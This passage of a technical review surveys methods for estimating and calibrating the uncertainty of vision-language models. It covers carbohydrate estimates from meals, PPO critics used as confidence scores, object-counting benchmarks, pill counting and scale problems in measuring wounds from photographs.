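These percentages probably overstate how often models ignore an image. A blurred dog is often still recognisable as a dog, so a model that used the image would also keep its answer. The link with errors was also uneven. On a test of whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the questions in the fifth least sensitive to blurring and on none in the most sensitive fifth. On a test of fine visual details the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% and 25%. Zhang therefore recommends the measure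 only as a supplement to other signals. It is most useful for detecting confident errors, as some wrong answers had an internal confidence above 99% and blurring the image hardly affected them.

For quantities, a better test would change the amount of food but keep its type recognisable. If a photograph shows half as much rice and the estimate stays at 45 g, the model is probably giving the carbohydrate in a typical serving. The 28 g for the cheese sandwich may also have been a typical value, in which case high confidence in it would reflect only how well the model had learned that value.

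### Cases in which the model's answer helps

Some models' stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones well. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables in text form. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% and was right 66% of the time, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.81, high enough for a system to use it to choose which answers to check. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% with an AUROC of 0.52, so its confidence was useless for that purpose. Both are older models, and only testing a particular model on a particular task can reveal such a difference.

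*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 VLMs and found that larger ones consistently gave better uncertainty estimates. All of them were weaker on mathematical and reasoning questions, and estimating carbohydrate from a photograph requires some mathematics and reasoning.

Combining a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence can also improve calibration. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two often disagree on multiple-choice questions about images, and used the disagreement as a warning. Its formula combines both signals with their degree of agreement, using weights fitted on questions with known answers. A final step shifts all the probabilities until their average matches the model's accuracy, which doesn't change how the answers rank by likelihood of error. The method lowered calibration error in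 open models and in GPT-4o.

A model's past results can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence from past experience. On a set of difficult image questions, the method did better than checking whether ten sampled answers agreed, and it used about a tenth of the compute. Stated confidence came close to the method's performance only for the strongest model.

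Researchers can also use past errors to correct stated intervals. Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of the model's stated interval and applied conformal prediction to these ratios. Suppose the method gives a ratio of 1.5 for a set of weighed meals. An estimate of 45 g with a stated interval of 40 to 50 g then gets a margin of 1.5 × 10 = 15 g on each side, so the corrected interval is 30 to 60 g. In their tests, coverage rose from at most 44% to near the 95% target for most combinations of model and question set. Epstein and colleagues used a similar correction, which brought coverage to 99% and cut the interval score at that level by more than half.

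Scaling the stated widths only beats a fixed margin if the model states wider intervals when its errors are larger. Qin and Andriushchenko report that all their models did. But they divided both the widths and the errors by the true value, which can produce part of this pattern by itself. For example, if a model always answers "100 to 200", its relative width is 0.67 and its relative error is 0 when the true value is 150, but they rise to 10 and 14 when the true value is 10.

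These corrections depend on new cases resembling the old ones, just as intervals built from past errors do. Ferdous fitted a correction to Qwen's confidence on clear photographs, where the model was right 99% of the time but stated only about 90% confidence. The correction raised the stated confidence and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On very dark photographs, the same correction would have raised 87% confidence to about 98%, when only 22% of the answers were right.

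## Training a model to predict its own error

Training can, at least in principle, improve how well a model ranks its answers by likely error, which rescaling its stated confidence doesn't do. The model's error on each labelled meal is known, so a network can learn which kinds of answers tend to be far off. Researchers have tried this with carbohydrate estimates from text and with questions about images, but apparently not with carbohydrate estimates from photographs.

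### A critic that predicts the reward

Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (July 2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, introduced CARE-PPO. It builds on PPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a score called the reward. PPO trains two networks together. The actor writes the answers, and the critic predicts the reward they will earn. Developers normally use the critic only during training. CARE-PPO keeps it as a confidence estimator:

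1. The actor reads a meal description, works out the carbohydrate in each item and gives a total.
2. The training program compares the total with the true value and gives a reward that falls as the error grows.
3. The actor shifts towards answers that earned more than the critic had predicted.
4. The critic shifts its prediction towards the reward that the answer earned.
5. In use, when nobody knows the true value, the critic reads the finished answer and its predicted reward serves as the confidence score.

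The last step took 74 milliseconds, compared with about 3 seconds for writing the answer.

The main version uses a reward shaped like a bell curve. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

reward = exp(−error² ÷ 2σ²),

where σ sets the tolerance, here 10 g. An error of 7.5 g earns exp(−56.25 ÷ 200), or about 0.75. An error of 30 g earns exp(−900 ÷ 200), or about 0.01.

A confidence of 0.75 is therefore a predicted average reward, not a 75% chance of being right. The critic should give 0.75 if all estimates of this kind are off by 7.5 g, but also if three in four are exactly right and the fourth is off by 40 g. At one unit of insulin per 10 g, the dose would be off by 0.75 units at every meal in the first case and by 4 units at one meal in four in the second.

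Turning the score into an interval requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, the average reward is σ ÷ √(σ² + s²). For a confidence of 0.75, s is then 8.8 g, and the 90% interval extends about 15 g on each side of the estimate.

Dhaliwal and colleagues also tried two rewards that are easier to interpret. With a linear reward, which is minus the error, the critic predicts the average error in grams. With a binary reward, which is 1 for an estimate within 7.5 g and 0 otherwise, the critic predicts the probability that the estimate is within that range. The linear reward also distinguishes between errors of 30 g and 100 g, whereas the bell curve gives both a reward close to zero. All three rewards treat overestimates and underestimates alike, which doesn't suit insulin dosing.

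### Sparsification error

Dhaliwal and colleagues judge the confidence scores by the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). They remove the least confident estimates step by step and record the MAE of those that remain, then repeat the process, removing the estimates with the largest errors first. AUSE is the area between the two curves, so it is zero when the confidence scores rank the errors perfectly.

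Suppose four estimates are off by 2, 4, 10 and 24 g, so the MAE is 10 g. Removing the estimates one at a time, largest error first, lowers the MAE to 5.3, 3 and 2 g. If removing the least confident estimates first takes out the 10 g error before the 24 g one, the MAE is instead 10, 3 and 2 g. The two curves differ by 4.7 g at one of the four points, so the average gap is about 1.2 g.

The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) depends only on the order of the confidence scores. For the same four predictions, scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 give the same AUSE as 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. AUSE therefore measures how well the scores rank the errors, not calibration, which *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) treats as a separate measure.

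AUSE also depends on the size of the errors, since doubling every error doubles it. For this reason, *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026), a study of tomography, uses a normalised version to compare rankings. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) divides AUSE by the MAE, and the same can be done with the carbohydrate results.

### Results on written meals

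The actors and critics were text-only Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which newer models have replaced. For training, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 26,549 meal descriptions from entries in the US food database. The test set was 4,826 descriptions from NutriBench, which, according to *NutriMLLM* (2026), pairs descriptions of real diets with human-verified nutrient labels.

The table shows the larger model's results, with the best confidence signal for each kind of training. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and "token entropy" measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

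| Training | MAE | Best confidence signal | AUSE | AUSE ÷ MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 g | Stated confidence | 6.0 g | 0.38 |
| Imitation | 9.8 g | Token entropy | 4.4 g | 0.45 |
| PPO, binary reward | 12.7 g | Critic | 2.9 g | 0.23 |
| PPO, linear reward | 11.9 g | Critic | 2.6 g | 0.22 |
| PPO, bell-curve reward | 10.4 g | Critic | 2.6 g | 0.25 |

The critic clearly ranks errors better than the other signals. On the same estimates from the model with the bell-curve reward, the critic had an AUSE of 2.6 g, compared with 4.2 g for stated confidence. The critic also did much better on a second task, predicting the prices of household appliances.

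The shape of the reward seems to matter less for the ranking. Dividing by the MAE removes the bell curve's advantage over the binary reward for both model sizes. Small differences between the rewards may also be due to chance. When Dhaliwal and colleagues varied σ from 8 to 12 g with the smaller model, its MAE ranged from 11.7 to 15.9 g with no clear trend.

The model trained by imitation gave the most accurate estimates, but the study didn't train an error predictor for it. The study compared a confidence signal trained on errors with signals that weren't, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary. A separate network trained to predict the imitation model's errors might combine the lowest MAE with a good ranking.

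### Good ranking with the wrong scale

The study doesn't report how often the true value fell within any margin, so readers can't tell from it whether the critic's outputs are calibrated. The distribution of those outputs came to resemble the distribution of rewards during training, but two distributions can match even if the individual predictions are wrong.

An uncertainty signal can rank errors well but greatly understate their size. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten networks to forecast flow in 269 river basins in western Canada and used the spread of their forecasts as the uncertainty signal. The spread ranked the errors almost perfectly, but the errors were about twice as large as the spread at ordinary flows and 18 times as large when the flow exceeded anything in the training record.

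Sorting the forecasts by predicted flow alone ranked the errors nearly as well, because large flows tend to have large errors. The same could be true of meals, so flagging every estimate above, say, 80 g of carbohydrate might catch many of the worst errors without a critic. Dhaliwal and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear how much the critic adds.

### Other languages and missing portions

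Dhaliwal and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar data, using 100 meal descriptions each in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic. With the bell-curve reward, the larger model's MAE rose from 10.4 to 24.6 g. Most of the increase probably came from the meals rather than the language, since English descriptions of the same meals reduced the error by only about 2 g.

AUSE rose to 5.8 g, roughly in proportion to the error, so the relative ranking remained about as good. The best signal for the imitation model had an AUSE of 12.2 g. But the smaller model's best critic was the one trained with the binary reward. The results also don't show whether any critic's confidence fell enough to reflect the larger errors. A critic that still predicted errors of about 10 g when they averaged 25 g could rank the meals well and still give intervals that were far too narrow.

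Training also affected how the models handled requests unrelated to food. When asked for a limerick about a fan of the Zelda video games, both imitation models answered with carbohydrate estimates, of 23.53 and 20 g. The smaller one did this on 73% of 500 unrelated requests, compared with 7.6% after training with the bell-curve reward.

The bigger obstacle to applying these results to photographs is that the inputs were text. Descriptions such as "100 grams of gluten-free granola with almond butter" give the portion size, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the food's composition and the arithmetic. A critic trained on such descriptions has had little chance to learn about scale ambiguity. With photographs, it would have to learn from the errors this ambiguity causes, and even then it could only estimate how large those errors usually are.

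### Training the spread of repeated answers

Another approach trains the model's repeated answers to vary by the right amount. Rewarding each answer only for being close to the truth tends to make them all alike, which removes information about uncertainty. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, therefore score a group of answers together:

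score = −(average distance from the truth) + ½ × (average distance between answers).

The second average runs over all ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself. Each answer then receives the difference between the group's score with it and without it.

Suppose a meal contains 50 g of carbohydrate and three answers are 30, 40 and 80 g. The group scores −8.9. Without the 80 g answer it would score −12.5, so that answer receives 3.6 points. The 30 g answer receives only 1.1, although it is closer to the truth, because the group already has another low answer, 40 g.

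Park and colleagues tested this method with Qwen3-4B on five sets of problems about computer code and molecules. After the same recalibration for every method, coverage of its 90% intervals missed the target by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 points for imitation and 42 for rewarding each answer separately for accuracy. The method could make the spread of repeated estimates a better guide to error for food photographs, but it would still need labelled meals and several queries per photograph.

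### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, April 2026) introduces a method that works with images. The model describes the picture, reasons about it and answers, then states one confidence for what it saw and another for its reasoning. The method combines the two with the harmonic mean, 2ab ÷ (a + b). This stays closer to the lower value than the ordinary average does, which makes sense because sound reasoning can't make up for a misread image. For example, confidences of 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.55 instead of 0.65.

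The reward for the combined confidence uses a rule from an earlier method for text, explained in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026). A correct answer earns one point, and the model loses the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average loss is smallest when the stated confidence equals the model's chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 points on average if it states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1.0.

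Confidence in what the model saw is harder to train, because the data has no labels for whether a description is right. Xiao and colleagues use a calculated score instead. They measure how much the probabilities of the description's words change when 80% of the image is hidden, and how decisively the model chose those words. A description gets a high score if it depends strongly on the image and the model chose its words decisively.

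The study trained and tested Qwen3-VL models, which newer ones have since replaced, on 13 sets of questions, mostly about mathematics and reasoning. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. For the 4-billion-parameter model, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.10, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and accuracy rose from 52% to 73%. The best competing training method had a calibration error of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.69.

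Splitting the confidence in two hardly helped by itself, but results improved when Xiao and colleagues added the image-based score to the reward. Training also made the model's confidence more sensitive to missing information. When the researchers removed the images from a set of mathematics problems, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the untrained model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70.

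The image-based score is less suited to estimating portions. For a sharp photograph of a plate of rice, the description "a mound of white rice on a round plate" would probably score high, because it depends on the image and the model can choose its words with confidence. But the photograph doesn't show how big the plate is. None of the 13 tests required estimating a weighed quantity.

### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

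*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026) tested whether VL-Calibration's confidence depends on the text that precedes it. Yang, Han and colleagues replaced parts of that text and measured how much the probabilities of the possible confidence scores changed. For the 4-billion-parameter version, replacing the image description with a different one barely changed these probabilities in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the question set. The figure for the untrained model was about 40%, but the comparison is rough because the two models required different procedures.

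Hiding all of the model's written reasoning slightly raised its confidence on eight of ten question sets. Average confidence was only about 5 percentage points lower for text with one planted error than for the correct version. There was also no systematic drop in confidence after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

These results are compatible with the improvement in calibration. Suppose a model gets 80% of geometry questions right and 40% of equally common chart questions, and states exactly those confidences. It is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.71, although it never checks an answer. Yang, Han and colleagues suggest that a model could get good calibration scores this way, by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty.

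This kind of confidence could still be useful for food photographs, because much of the uncertainty depends on the picture. A stew should have a wider range than an apple, whatever answer the model gives. But this confidence wouldn't show that the model had mistaken a bagel for a bread roll this time, or that it had answered 110 g for a plate it usually estimates at 80 g.

The study examined confidence that models write in their answers, so its findings may not apply to CARE-PPO's critic. It would be easy to run a similar test on the critic by changing the total in a finished answer from 45 to 90 g and seeing whether its prediction changes.

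### A fair test on weighed food photographs

A test of CARE-PPO with photographs could build on *Food-R1* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a VLM on food photographs with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning about calories. *Food-R1*'s training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question instead of using a critic, so the test would have to add a critic.

The test needs carbohydrate values from weighed food. If the values came from people's own food records, an apparent model error could be a mistake in the record. *NutriMLLM* describes a public collection of 3,311 everyday photographs that 95 people took with their own phones. These photographs would be more realistic, but their labels come from the participants' food records.

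The training and test photographs also have to show different plates. The cafeteria collection Nutrition5k often shows the same plate several times as staff added food. When Lian drew test dishes from it at random, 84% had a near-duplicate in the training set. The network came within 10% of the true weight for 58% of the dishes with a near-duplicate and 40% of the others. A critic trained and tested on near-duplicates would look better than it is, because it would learn how small the errors are on familiar dishes. The training set should also leave out some foods and at least one camera entirely. The Perth meals in *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* could provide an unfamiliar kitchen.

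The test should then compare a trained confidence signal with simpler alternatives on the same estimates, such as the size of the estimate, the spread of repeated estimates, and an error predictor added to a model after training. AUSE divided by the MAE would show how well each signal ranks errors. To compare coverage and interval scores, the test should also turn each signal into 90% intervals, using the same labelled meals to set their width. About 200 separate meals per setting would usually be enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 80%. For insulin dosing, the results should count large overestimates separately.

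Researchers could test whether the confidence reflects scale ambiguity by photographing the same plates with and without a bank card beside them. Adding the card should raise confidence only as much as it reduces the errors. If confidence rises more than that, the model has merely learned to associate cards with easy photographs.

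## Counting objects in photographs

Counting largely avoids scale ambiguity, because a small biscuit near the lens and a large one further away each count as one. The answer is a whole number, so a model can get it exactly right, and a person can often check it by counting the same objects. Errors come from objects that overlap, crowd together or lie out of sight, and from familiar things that don't have their usual number of parts.

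The correct count depends on the question. For example, a traffic photograph can have different correct counts for "vehicles", "parked cars" and "moving cars" (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026, *Object Counting Across Modalities*). Sometimes nobody can establish the correct count. Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) planned to use crowd photographs for the densest scenes in *HoloCount*, a benchmark of 2,480 counting questions. Many of the photographs were too ambiguous to verify, so the researchers scattered symbols on a blank canvas instead.

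### Crowding and hidden objects

*CountQA* (Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on cluttered everyday photographs, and the best answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer VLMs on photographs from FSC-147, a standard collection with a hand-placed dot on every object. The table shows how often five of these newer models gave the exact count when asked for only a number. The companies behind all five have released newer models since.

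| Objects in the photograph | 8–15 | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 70% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 75% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 or 40 photographs, so small differences mean little, but accuracy clearly falls as the number of objects rises. The number alone doesn't explain the fall, because Gemini 3.7 Flash counted black dots on a white background without error in 50 pictures of up to 60 dots and stayed at least 80% accurate up to about 150 dots. Real photographs also have overlapping objects, shadows and objects cut off by the frame.

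A wrong count can still be close. With 61 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 5.5 on average, or about 8%, and some of that error may come from mistakes in the labels. With 41 to 60 objects, Claude Sonnet 5 was off by 14.1 on average, or more than a quarter.

Errors on dense scenes don't always follow a bell curve. On the scattered symbols in *HoloCount*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was exactly right 49% of the time, within 5% of the true count 79% of the time, and within 10% only 82% of the time. Its mean absolute error was 10.5. If the scenes contain about 100 symbols, as the error figures suggest, the remaining 18% of its answers must have been off by about 50 on average. The model either counted well or missed roughly half the symbols. An interval of plus or minus 10% would be too wide for most of these scenes and far too narrow for the rest.

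Hidden objects also lower accuracy. Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered 89% of ordinary *HoloCount* questions correctly and 61% of those with heavily overlapping objects. The two sets of photographs come from different collections, so overlap may not explain the whole difference. An object that is completely out of sight can only be inferred. *CAPTURe* (2025) tests this kind of inference with objects in a regular pattern, part of which is covered. Such a pattern lets a person work out how many eggs are under a hand that covers one corner of a full tray, but there is no pattern to use when counting people hidden behind a van.

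Models also count things that aren't there. When *HoloCount* tested models on objects missing from the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered zero only 55% of the time, the worst result of any model, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did so 96% of the time. Accuracy in counting objects that are present therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise when there are none.

### When the usual number is wrong

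Familiar objects cause a different kind of error. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things, such as by adding a third leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all since replaced. The models were right on every unaltered picture tested, but on only 17% of the altered ones and 1% of the birds with an extra leg. About 76% of their answers for the altered pictures were the usual number.

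These objects are easy to count, so poor visual perception isn't a good explanation for the errors. Covering the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings had prompted the usual answer.

Newer models still make this error, though less often. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When a model was wrong about an altered picture, it gave the usual number 77% of the time.

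The two tests use different pictures and questions, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% doesn't measure progress exactly. Accuracy also varies a lot between models. On similar pictures in *HoloCount*, such as a lobster with one claw, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73.6% of the time, while most older open models were right 20% to 40% of the time.

The models wrongly gave the usual number for about 65% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. This matters for inspection, where the purpose of counting is often to find a missing bolt or tablet.

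Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. Letting four of them reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points. Reasoning helped much more with counting in general, improving the Qwen3.5 models by 11 to 15 points in *HoloCount*.

### Repeating the count

Repeating the query is unlikely to expose this kind of error. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the open models set to always pick the most probable next token, so a repeat would normally give the same wrong number. Asking another model may not help, since the usual number of legs is the same whichever model is asked.

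Random sampling can reveal some miscounts. When LLaVA counted three baseball players as "four", its answer varied across samples, perhaps because photographs have no usual number of players. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports that the model's visual attention had settled on three separate spots, so the error arose after the model had located the players.

Jia and colleagues tested how well agreement between repeated counts indicates that they are correct. Qwen3-VL-8B counted the dots in each of 68 pictures twice in the same order, placing a numbered mark on each dot. The two counts matched on 65% of the pictures, but only 21% of all its counts were right. At least two thirds of the matching pairs were therefore wrong, even if every correct count was part of a matching pair.

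Rotating the picture by 180 degrees was a stricter test. Rotation doesn't change the true number, so if the counts before and after differ, at least one is wrong. Qwen's two counts matched on only 30% of the pictures, although the rotated ones were no harder for it to count. The counts from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was more accurate, matched on 87%. A program can rotate an existing picture, whereas a second view of a meal requires another photograph.

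### Three ways of counting

How a system counts determines what evidence a reviewer can use to judge its answer. A VLM that answers directly gives the reviewer only a number and, if the provider reveals it, the probability of that number. The three-player example shows how misleading that probability can be. The number may also be less accurate than the information inside the model would allow. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small VLM to count up to 49 stones on pictures of Go boards. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it never gave the right number. Yet a simple classifier recovered the true count by checking the model's image features for a stone at each position and adding up the results. With an open model, a reviewer could treat a difference between the model's answer and the classifier's count as a warning.

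Models that answer directly can also make rare but very large errors that don't show up in the mean absolute error (MAE). *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compared vision-language models with image generators that paint a dot on each object for a program to count. GPT-5.4 answering directly and GPT-Image-2 painting dots both had an MAE of 8.6 objects. But the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight, was 44.4 for GPT-5.4 and 15.6 for GPT-Image-2.

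A simplified case shows how different these are. Suppose a share p of the counts is off by e objects and the rest are exact. Then

MAE = p × e and RMSE = √p × e, so p = (MAE ÷ RMSE)² and e = RMSE² ÷ MAE.

GPT-5.4's figures correspond to an error of 229 objects on 4% of the pictures, and GPT-Image-2's to an error of 28 objects on 30% of them. Real errors vary more than this, but a system with GPT-5.4's pattern needs a way to catch rare, very large errors more than it needs a slightly wider margin. *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026) reports a similar contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and GeCo, a specialised counting model. Gemini had the lower average error (5.5 against 10.8) but the higher RMSE (27.1 against 18.6).

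Marking each object leaves evidence that a person can inspect. In one photograph of 46 logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 32 when it answered directly and 46 when Jia and colleagues let it place marks. It had marked 44 logs correctly, put a second mark on one of them, put another mark on nothing and missed two logs. The total was correct because these errors cancelled out, and only someone looking at the marks would notice them.

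But marking rarely made the models more accurate. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on photographs of 2 to 10 objects from 66% to 79%, but lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on dots from 48% to 18%. The marks are useful evidence only if the answer depends on them. When the researchers secretly removed one correct mark, Gemini 3.7 Flash usually noticed and replaced it. Claude Sonnet 5's marks missed 78% of the objects, and its final answer matched the number of marks only about half the time, so a reviewer would learn little about the answer by checking them.

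Specialised detectors add a score to each object they find and count those above a threshold. If the scores are calibrated probabilities and the errors are independent, they give a spread for the total:

expected count = sum of p, variance = sum of p × (1 − p).

Suppose a detector gives 28 tablets a probability of 0.99 and four doubtful shapes a probability of 0.5. The expected count is 29.7 and the standard deviation about 1.1, so a 90% interval runs from roughly 28 to 32. A reviewer would need to look at only four places. But the calculation leaves out any tablet that the detector missed completely, and one reflection across the tray could cause errors on all four doubtful shapes at once.

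Density maps suit crowds and cells that are too tightly packed to separate. As Owusu and Sheshappanavar explain, the network assigns each small area of the picture a fraction of an object, and the fractions add up to the count. The map shows which areas contribute most, but it doesn't identify individual objects. A value of 0.5 could mean half of a clearly visible person or a 50% chance of a whole one, so the map alone doesn't provide an uncertainty interval for the count.

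### Intervals around a count

An interval around a count can be a single number. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted exactly right in 92% of the photographs of 2 to 10 objects, so on similar photographs its answer alone would work as a 90% interval. On the photographs of 61 to 80 objects, an interval made up of only its answer would contain the true count 20% of the time.

Models gave poor intervals when asked for them in an early test that used few images. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) asked older Claude, Gemini and GPT-4V models for 95% intervals on difficult counts, some of them impossible, such as bamboo plants whose stems were out of view. The share of intervals that contained the true number was mostly below 25%. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, so much of the problem was that the intervals were too narrow. The prompt in *UNICBench* (2026) leaves no room for uncertainty.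 It tells models to reply with only a number and never to say that they can't count, so the scores don't measure whether a model would have declined the hopeless cases.

Conformal prediction can set the margin of error from past counts, but using one margin for all pictures works poorly when errors grow with the number of objects. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) shows this with forecasts of deaths, which are also whole numbers with many zeros and a few very large values. Standard 90% intervals covered the zeros far too often and the large numbers too rarely. Calibrating separately for seven ranges of values brought coverage close to 90% in most of them, but made the intervals wider.

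The same idea could work for photographs. Suppose past errors give a margin of 1 for true counts up to 15, 3 for counts of 16 to 25, and 8 for counts of 26 to 40. The model estimates 24. The true count's range is unknown, so the system tests every possible count against the margin for that count's range. It keeps 21 to 25, which are within 3 of the estimate, and 26 to 32, which are within 8. The resulting interval, 21 to 32, extends further above the estimate than below it, which suits models that tend to undercount crowded scenes.

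Such margins could still fail on pictures with far more or fewer objects than the model has seen. Gustafsson and colleagues found this failure when they tested cell-count intervals. A guarantee for individual cells doesn't solve the problem. The method in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) produces several possible outlines for a cell, at least one of which closely matches the true outline about 80% of the time. These outlines could help show whether a blob is one cell or two, but the 80% rate doesn't measure how often the total for the whole image is right.

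### Counting pills

Miscounting tablets can leave a patient with too few or too many. Phone apps can count tablets from a photograph, and *Assessment of Pitfalls in an AI-Based Pill-Counting Application* examines one, the Japanese app Yakushimarukazuko. The researchers placed three kinds of supplement on a tray in different orientations to see whether the arrangement affected the app's count.

Arrangement is worth testing because the person taking the photograph can change it. In the dot pictures that Jia and colleagues used, GPT-5 mini was right 62.5% of the time on the main set, where the dots were mostly separate, and 16.7% of the time on a second set, where dots in clusters could touch. The second set also had more dots on average, which explains part of the drop. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted all of the touching dots correctly. Spreading the tablets out takes a few seconds and removes much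 of the difficulty for a weaker model.

Pill counts can also show whether patients take their medicine. *Objective Assessment of Medication Adherence Through Automated Pill Detection* compares the number of pills visible in patients' own photographs with the prescribed dose. It notes that most earlier work identifies the type of pill, and that counting doses in daily life has been studied little. If the photograph shows three tablets and the dose is four, the patient may have forgotten one, or one may be hidden behind another. The system could prompt the patient to move the tablets apart and take a second photograph.

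In both settings, the system knows what the count should be, which it doesn't when it estimates the carbohydrate in a meal. Suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 trays with 30 tablets each, and 200 of them are one tablet out. A model counts 95% of trays exactly and is otherwise one too high or one too low, equally often. The system flags every tray for which the model's count isn't 30:

- It flags 195 of the 200 wrong trays and misses five, where the model's error happens to cancel the tablet error.
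- It also flags 490 correct trays.

A pharmacist or technician then recounts 685 trays instead of 10,000. Marks on the photograph would make this quicker, because the person could look for a tablet that was unmarked or marked twice before counting everything again.

The calculation assumes that the model's errors don't depend on the expected number. If the prompt includes the expected count of 30 tablets, or if the model has learned that a familiar pack always contains 30, the model may answer 30 for a tray of 29. If it did so for half of the wrong trays, at least 100 wrong trays would pass unnoticed, and the model would seem more accurate because it would probably flag fewer correct trays too. The prompt should therefore leave out the prescribed number, and the software should compare that number with the model's count afterwards. A test of the system also needs plenty of trays with a tablet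 missing, since a model that always answered 30 would be right on 98% of the trays in this example.

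## Measuring lengths and sizes from photographs

Moving the camera back from thirty tablets doesn't change their number, but each tablet covers fewer pixels. A photograph gives lengths only in pixels, and converting them to centimetres takes at least one more piece of information, because a small object nearby can cover as many pixels as a large one farther away (scale ambiguity).

### Where the scale comes from

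The simplest way to find the scale of a photograph is to use an object of known size in the picture. If a sticker 1 cm wide is 40 pixels wide in the photograph and a cut beside it is 200 pixels long, the cut is 5 cm long. The calculation needs no information about the camera, but it assumes that the sticker and the cut are equally far from the lens.

A depth sensor or rangefinder measures the distance to the object. If the focal length is also known, the pinhole formula then gives the object's size. A distance that is 5% too long makes the estimated size 5% too large. The focal length alone isn't enough, as the example of the side plate and the dinner plate showed.

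Software can work out the shape of a scene by triangulation from photographs taken at several positions. To work out its size, the software also needs the distance between those positions, because a doll's house and a real house give identical pictures if the camera's movements shrink along with the house. A phone can use its motion sensors to estimate how far it moved between photographs.

Without any of these, a model has to rely on typical sizes. It can recognise a mug and answer "10 cm", but the accuracy of that answer depends roughly on how much mugs vary in size. A calibrated interval would have to be as wide as the range of sizes of mugs that could look like this one.

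### A marker nearer than the object

If a marker and an object are at different distances from the lens, the marker gives the wrong scale:

measured length = true length × marker distance ÷ object distance.

Suppose a phone is 20 cm above a wound 5 cm long, and the sticker lies on swollen skin 2 cm nearer the lens. The wound then measures 5 × 18 ÷ 20 = 4.5 cm, which is 10% too short. The percentage error in area is almost twice as large, because area grows with the square of length. A wound of 10 cm² measures 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 cm², or 19% too small. With the phone 60 cm away, the same 2 cm difference in height makes the measured area only 7% too small, so moving the phone back helps as long as the wound still covers enough pixels.

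Tilting the camera causes a similar error. A 30° tilt makes a flat wound look 13% shorter in one direction, so software that takes its scale from the other direction underestimates the area by 13%. Two markers on opposite sides of the wound can reveal a tilt, since the nearer one looks larger.

The marker may also be the wrong size. *Comparative Analysis of Mathematical Models and App-Based Measurement* measured wounds on elephants with the phone app imitoMeasure, which uses a paper marker that the veterinary team printed and cut out. If a printer shrinks such a marker to 95% scale, lengths come out 5% too large and areas 11% too large.

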